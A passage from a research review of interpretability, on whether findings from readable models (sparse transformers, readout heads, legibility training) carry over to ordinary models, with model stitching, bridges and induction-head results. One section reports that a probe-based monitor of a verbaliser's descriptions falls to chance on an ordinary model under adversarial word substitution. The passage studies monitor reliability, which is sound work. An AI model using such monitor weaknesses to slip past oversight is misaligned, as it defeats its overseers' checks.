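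Ordinary training can also make a model depend more on what it writes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at successive stages of training, with no reward for legibility. Linear probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after the first stage, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and after the last, which rewards correct answers. But models from every stage answered correctly more often when given reasoning written by the final model. Blocking attention to statements about carrying also disturbed later predictions more in the final model than in the model from the first stage.

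So the probe scores stayed level while the use of written steps changed. The scores also don't show that the models used the carries the probes could read. When Dalton replaced hidden states to reverse a carry, none of 64 attempts produced the predicted answer, and a method that learned which part of the state to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases for the first model and 12.5% for the last. Hong and colleagues also rewarded correct answers, so some of the change in multiplication may have come from that. Repeating their interventions on models trained only for correct answers would help separate the two effects.

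## Do findings from models trained to be readable hold for ordinary models?

Hong and colleagues trained language models with a reward that led them to rely on the partial products they wrote down, which they had often ignored before. Anyone who studied only the trained models would be wrong about how the originals multiply. Every finding from a model trained to be readable carries some risk of this error, and the risk grows with how much one infers from the finding about ordinary models.

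### Information, reader or mechanism

A finding can carry over in three senses, which need increasingly demanding evidence:

- **Same information.** The ordinary model's hidden states contain the same fact. Fresh probes on a matched control can test this.
- **Shared reader.** A probe from the readable model works on the ordinary one after a simple map has translated the hidden states. The test needs pairs of states from the same inputs, a map fitted without labels for the fact, and new inputs to try it on.
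- **Shared mechanism.** Both models reach their outputs by the same steps. Researchers have to make the same intervention in both and get matching effects, ideally also on inputs where the supposed mechanism should fail.

A shared linear reader guarantees that a linear probe can also find the information in the ordinary model. Let h be the ordinary model's state for some input, and suppose that A h + c approximates the readable model's state for the same input. A linear probe with weights v and offset b then gives

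v · (A h + c) + b = (Aᵀ v) · h + (v · c + b)

The right-hand side is also a linear probe on h, so a translated probe can't beat the best linear probe fitted directly to the ordinary model. If that probe fails, no map of this kind will help.

Fresh probes read Dingeto's lists of recent words much less accurately on the ordinary Pythia-160M than on the model with readout heads. Dingeto also tested a monitor that uses a probe on the hidden state to check a verbaliser's descriptions of that state. An adversary replaced a true word in a description with a word absent from the text, choosing the one that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe then had to rank true words above the false replacements. Its AUC was 0.952 on the model with heads and 0.508, about chance, on the ordinary model. Even when the false words were random, the probe reached only 0.729 on the ordinary model, compared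 with 0.993 on the model with heads. A developer who tested this monitor only on the readable model would badly overestimate how well it works on an ordinary one. Even on the readable model, the monitor had no advantage for words without a head.

### Moving a reader between models

Dingeto moved probes between story models trained with different random seeds and found that two ordinary models can hold the same information but need different probes to read it. Ordinary training doesn't determine which direction in the hidden state stores a character's name, so the direction differs from run to run.

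Affine maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, so repairing these probes took more than a small correction. A finding such as "unit 40 stores the name" therefore shouldn't transfer even between two runs of the same program, but "an affine map of the state gives the name" can.

Models of different sizes are a harder case. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two affine maps between the hidden states of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, one in each direction. They trained the maps to minimise squared error, with a penalty when mapping a state to the other model and back did not recover the original. They then ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the hidden states into the other model and ran its later layers on them. The table gives the prediction loss in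 nats.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues see this as support for a weak form of universality, the idea that models trained on the same data learn similar features. The best combination almost matched GPT-2 small, but every combination did worse than the smaller model alone, by up to 0.76 nats. An affine map evidently carries over much, but not all, of what the second model needs.

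Individual probes transferred between models better than whole internal states did. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's translated states as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Directions that make Gemma-2 answer in another language worked well for some languages and badly for others after being translated between models, and they tended to work better for more common languages.

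To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small using sentences rewritten to keep their structure but change their content, for example from a list of fruit to a list of pets. They classified features that stayed active in all versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently to GPT-2 medium. Semantic features split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred at all. This is a problem for oversight, which usually depends more on a text's content than on its structure.

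One transferred feature also shows that a shared reader doesn't establish a shared mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the feature helped switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the translated feature did the same to one head but also helped switch attention on, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

All of these pairs are ordinary models with the same training data and tokenizer, so they don't show how well a map would work between a readable model and an ordinary one. Results from image models are somewhat encouraging. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined models trained with different objectives and data. Training the map to match hidden states at the join often lost accuracy, especially in early layers. Training it to match the second model's states just before the final output made the joined models work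 reliably. A failed map may therefore reflect how it was trained, and doesn't prove that the two models are incompatible.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

The most direct attempt to carry a mechanism from a readable model to an ordinary one comes from OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues took a dense model that was already trained and trained a sparse one to follow it step by step. They placed a bridge before every attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The decoder is linear, while the encoder also sets all but the largest values to zero.

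Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse states at bridge i, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. The matching loss is

Σᵢ [ error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

where the error is a normalised squared distance. Matching states alone might leave out small details that later layers need, so the team also trained on mixed runs. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to some bridge, the encoder translates its state, and the sparse model finishes the job. In the other kind, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Two more loss terms penalise the KL divergence between these runs' predictions and the original dense model's. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary loss for predicting text.

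A four-layer model has eight such layers, so there are 256 ways to choose a sparse or dense version of each. Training uses only the combinations that switch between the sparse and dense models once, which Gao and colleagues treat as an approximation to all 256.

They then tested whether an edit in the sparse model has the intended effect in the dense one. After pruning the sparse model to the circuit that closes quotation marks, they picked by hand one number in its hidden state that records the type of the opening quote. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The team worked out how this number would have differed if the quote had been single, and used the bridge to turn the difference into an edit of the dense model:

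change at token t = m × (a′ₜ − aₜ) × r

Here aₜ is the number's value for the double quote and a′ₜ is its value for the single quote. The bridge supplies r, the matching direction in the dense model's state, after a correction for the two models' different scales. The strength m runs from 0 to 1.

The edit sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. A second test used code in which a colon should follow "while True" and a new line should follow "return True". One number in the sparse model was strongly negative on lines that start with words such as "while" and "if". Carrying an edit of this number over to the dense model made it more likely to put a colon after "return True". This effect was weaker than the first, and Gao and colleagues describe it as consistent with a partial edit.

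This is very early evidence. It covers two simple tasks in one four-layer dense model, with a different sparse model for each task and a single hand-picked number edited in each sparse model. The edits test only one link in each circuit. In the quotes task, the result shows that the dense model's later layers respond to the translated direction, but not how the model found the opening quote or worked out its type. Researchers can often find a direction with such an effect in the dense model alone, by subtracting its average state for one kind of string from its average state for the other. They could test more of the mechanism by carrying over an edit to the neuron that detects the opening quote and checking whether the dense model's attention moves.

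### Why imitation helps and what it leaves open

A bridged sparse model is still better evidence about a dense model than a sparse model trained alone. The latter is trained to predict the same kind of text, but nothing ties its intermediate steps to those of any dense model. Gao and colleagues found that the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models with different seeds. Different mechanisms can produce such similar behaviour, however. A bridged model must also reach, at every layer, a state that can be translated into one from which the dense model can continue. A mechanism that performed the computation in a different order would usually raise the loss.

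Differences can still remain between one bridge and the next. Suppose that a layer has to turn a number x into its absolute value. Two networks can do this with

- network 1: max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
- network 2: 2 × max(0, x) − x

Both networks give the same output for every input, such as 3 when x is 3 or −3. Bridges before and after this layer would therefore match perfectly, and every mixed run would give the right answer. A researcher can tell the networks apart only by intervening inside the layer. For example, if the unit max(0, x) is set to zero when x is 3, network 1 gives 0 and network 2 gives −3.

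Bridges are also imperfect in practice, and any part of the dense state that the decoder fails to reproduce could carry a mechanism that the sparse model lacks. Because training compares the models on ordinary text, they may still behave differently on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an overseer worries about.

### Many networks with the same loss

The two absolute-value networks illustrate a general reason to doubt that these findings hold for ordinary models. When several networks perform a task equally well, which one ordinary training reaches depends on factors such as the starting weights or the step size. Adding a readability objective favours the more readable networks. Suppose that two networks both have a task loss of 2.00, but their readability losses are 0.9 and 0.1. If the readability loss is weighted by w = 0.01, the total losses are 2.009 and 2.001, so the second network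 has the lower total even though the task losses are equal.

The task loss is 2.00 either way. An increase in task loss of close to zero nats is therefore poor evidence that an objective merely exposed the ordinary mechanism, because switching to an equally good alternative wouldn't raise the loss either. A small increase makes a readable model more practical to use, but not more representative of other models.

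Networks can perform similarly but have different internals. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks reached the same loss with very different neurons, and one of Sharma and colleagues' bracket models found the matching bracket in a different layer from the others. Neither difference required a readability objective, so even a finding from one ordinary model may not hold for another.

How much this argument matters in practice depends on the task and on training. Some tasks may have only one efficient solution, which a network would learn with or without the added objective. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers of all sizes share certain circuit patterns. Training also doesn't always reach the solution with the lowest total loss. If no gradual path leads from one mechanism to another, adding the objective to a finished model may leave its mechanism in place,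 whereas training from scratch could produce a different one. Starting from a finished model doesn't guarantee that its mechanism will survive, though. The most important attention heads before and after Draye and colleagues' sparse post-training overlapped by only about 40% to 50%.

### Induction heads

Researchers have followed one mechanism from simplified models into much larger ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains "Mia Lopez" and later "Mia", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lopez" next. In two-layer models, this takes two heads. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Lopez" records that "Mia" came before it. The induction head uses that record to find "Lopez" and copies it.

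Anthropic researchers first worked out the induction head mechanism in small transformers that had attention layers but no feedforward layers. They used no readability loss, but leaving out the feedforward layers served a similar purpose by making the mathematics easier to follow. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of many sizes and tested whether they explain in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match.

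Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for two claims:

| Model | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feedforward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weaker for larger models, which are more like those in use. In small models, researchers could remove attention heads and measure the effect, but in large ones they relied mainly on correlations.

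Later work filled part of this gap and found that the answer depends on model size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a different measure, accuracy on new tasks after ten worked examples in the prompt. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Adding these outputs to a prompt with scrambled answers can restore the right behaviour.

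Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but heads that score highly for one role tend to score fairly highly for the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

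The two measures capture different abilities, so these results don't contradict everything in the earlier paper. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two kinds of head may also be developmentally linked, since many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. So the mechanism found in simplified models exists in larger ones, but a prediction from small models about which heads matter most for learning from examples would have been wrong.

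### Easier to find, but not more important

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads and compared the results with ordinary training, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They mixed short strings of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text. The strings were frequent at first and disappeared by the end of training. This intervention changes the data and adds no loss term, but like a readability objective, it is meant to bring out a chosen structure.

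In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the copied strings made induction heads appear two to three layers earlier than in the controls. Among models with a billion parameters, the ordinary model had the earlier and stronger peaks. Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction head in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on 19 simple tasks with examples in the prompt.

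| Parameters | Ordinary, induction heads removed | Ordinary, random heads removed | Copied strings, induction heads removed | Copied strings, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the ordinary model more at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training concentrates the work in a few heads, while training with copied strings produces more redundant ones. But relative to removing random heads, the drop at 0.5 billion parameters is smaller for the ordinary model (10.4 points) than for the one trained with copied strings (14.1 points). A 17% improvement from removing random heads also suggests that the measurements are noisy.

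The models trained with the copied strings also predicted text less well. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with the strings and 14.1 without them, and in the smallest models it was 25.8 and 21.8. The strings replaced some natural text, and that loss could itself have changed how the models learned from examples. A comparison at equal loss would separate that effect from the change in the heads. The experiment doesn't settle which kind of training makes a model depend more on its induction heads, but it gives no reason to assume that a mechanism matters more because training has made it easier to find.
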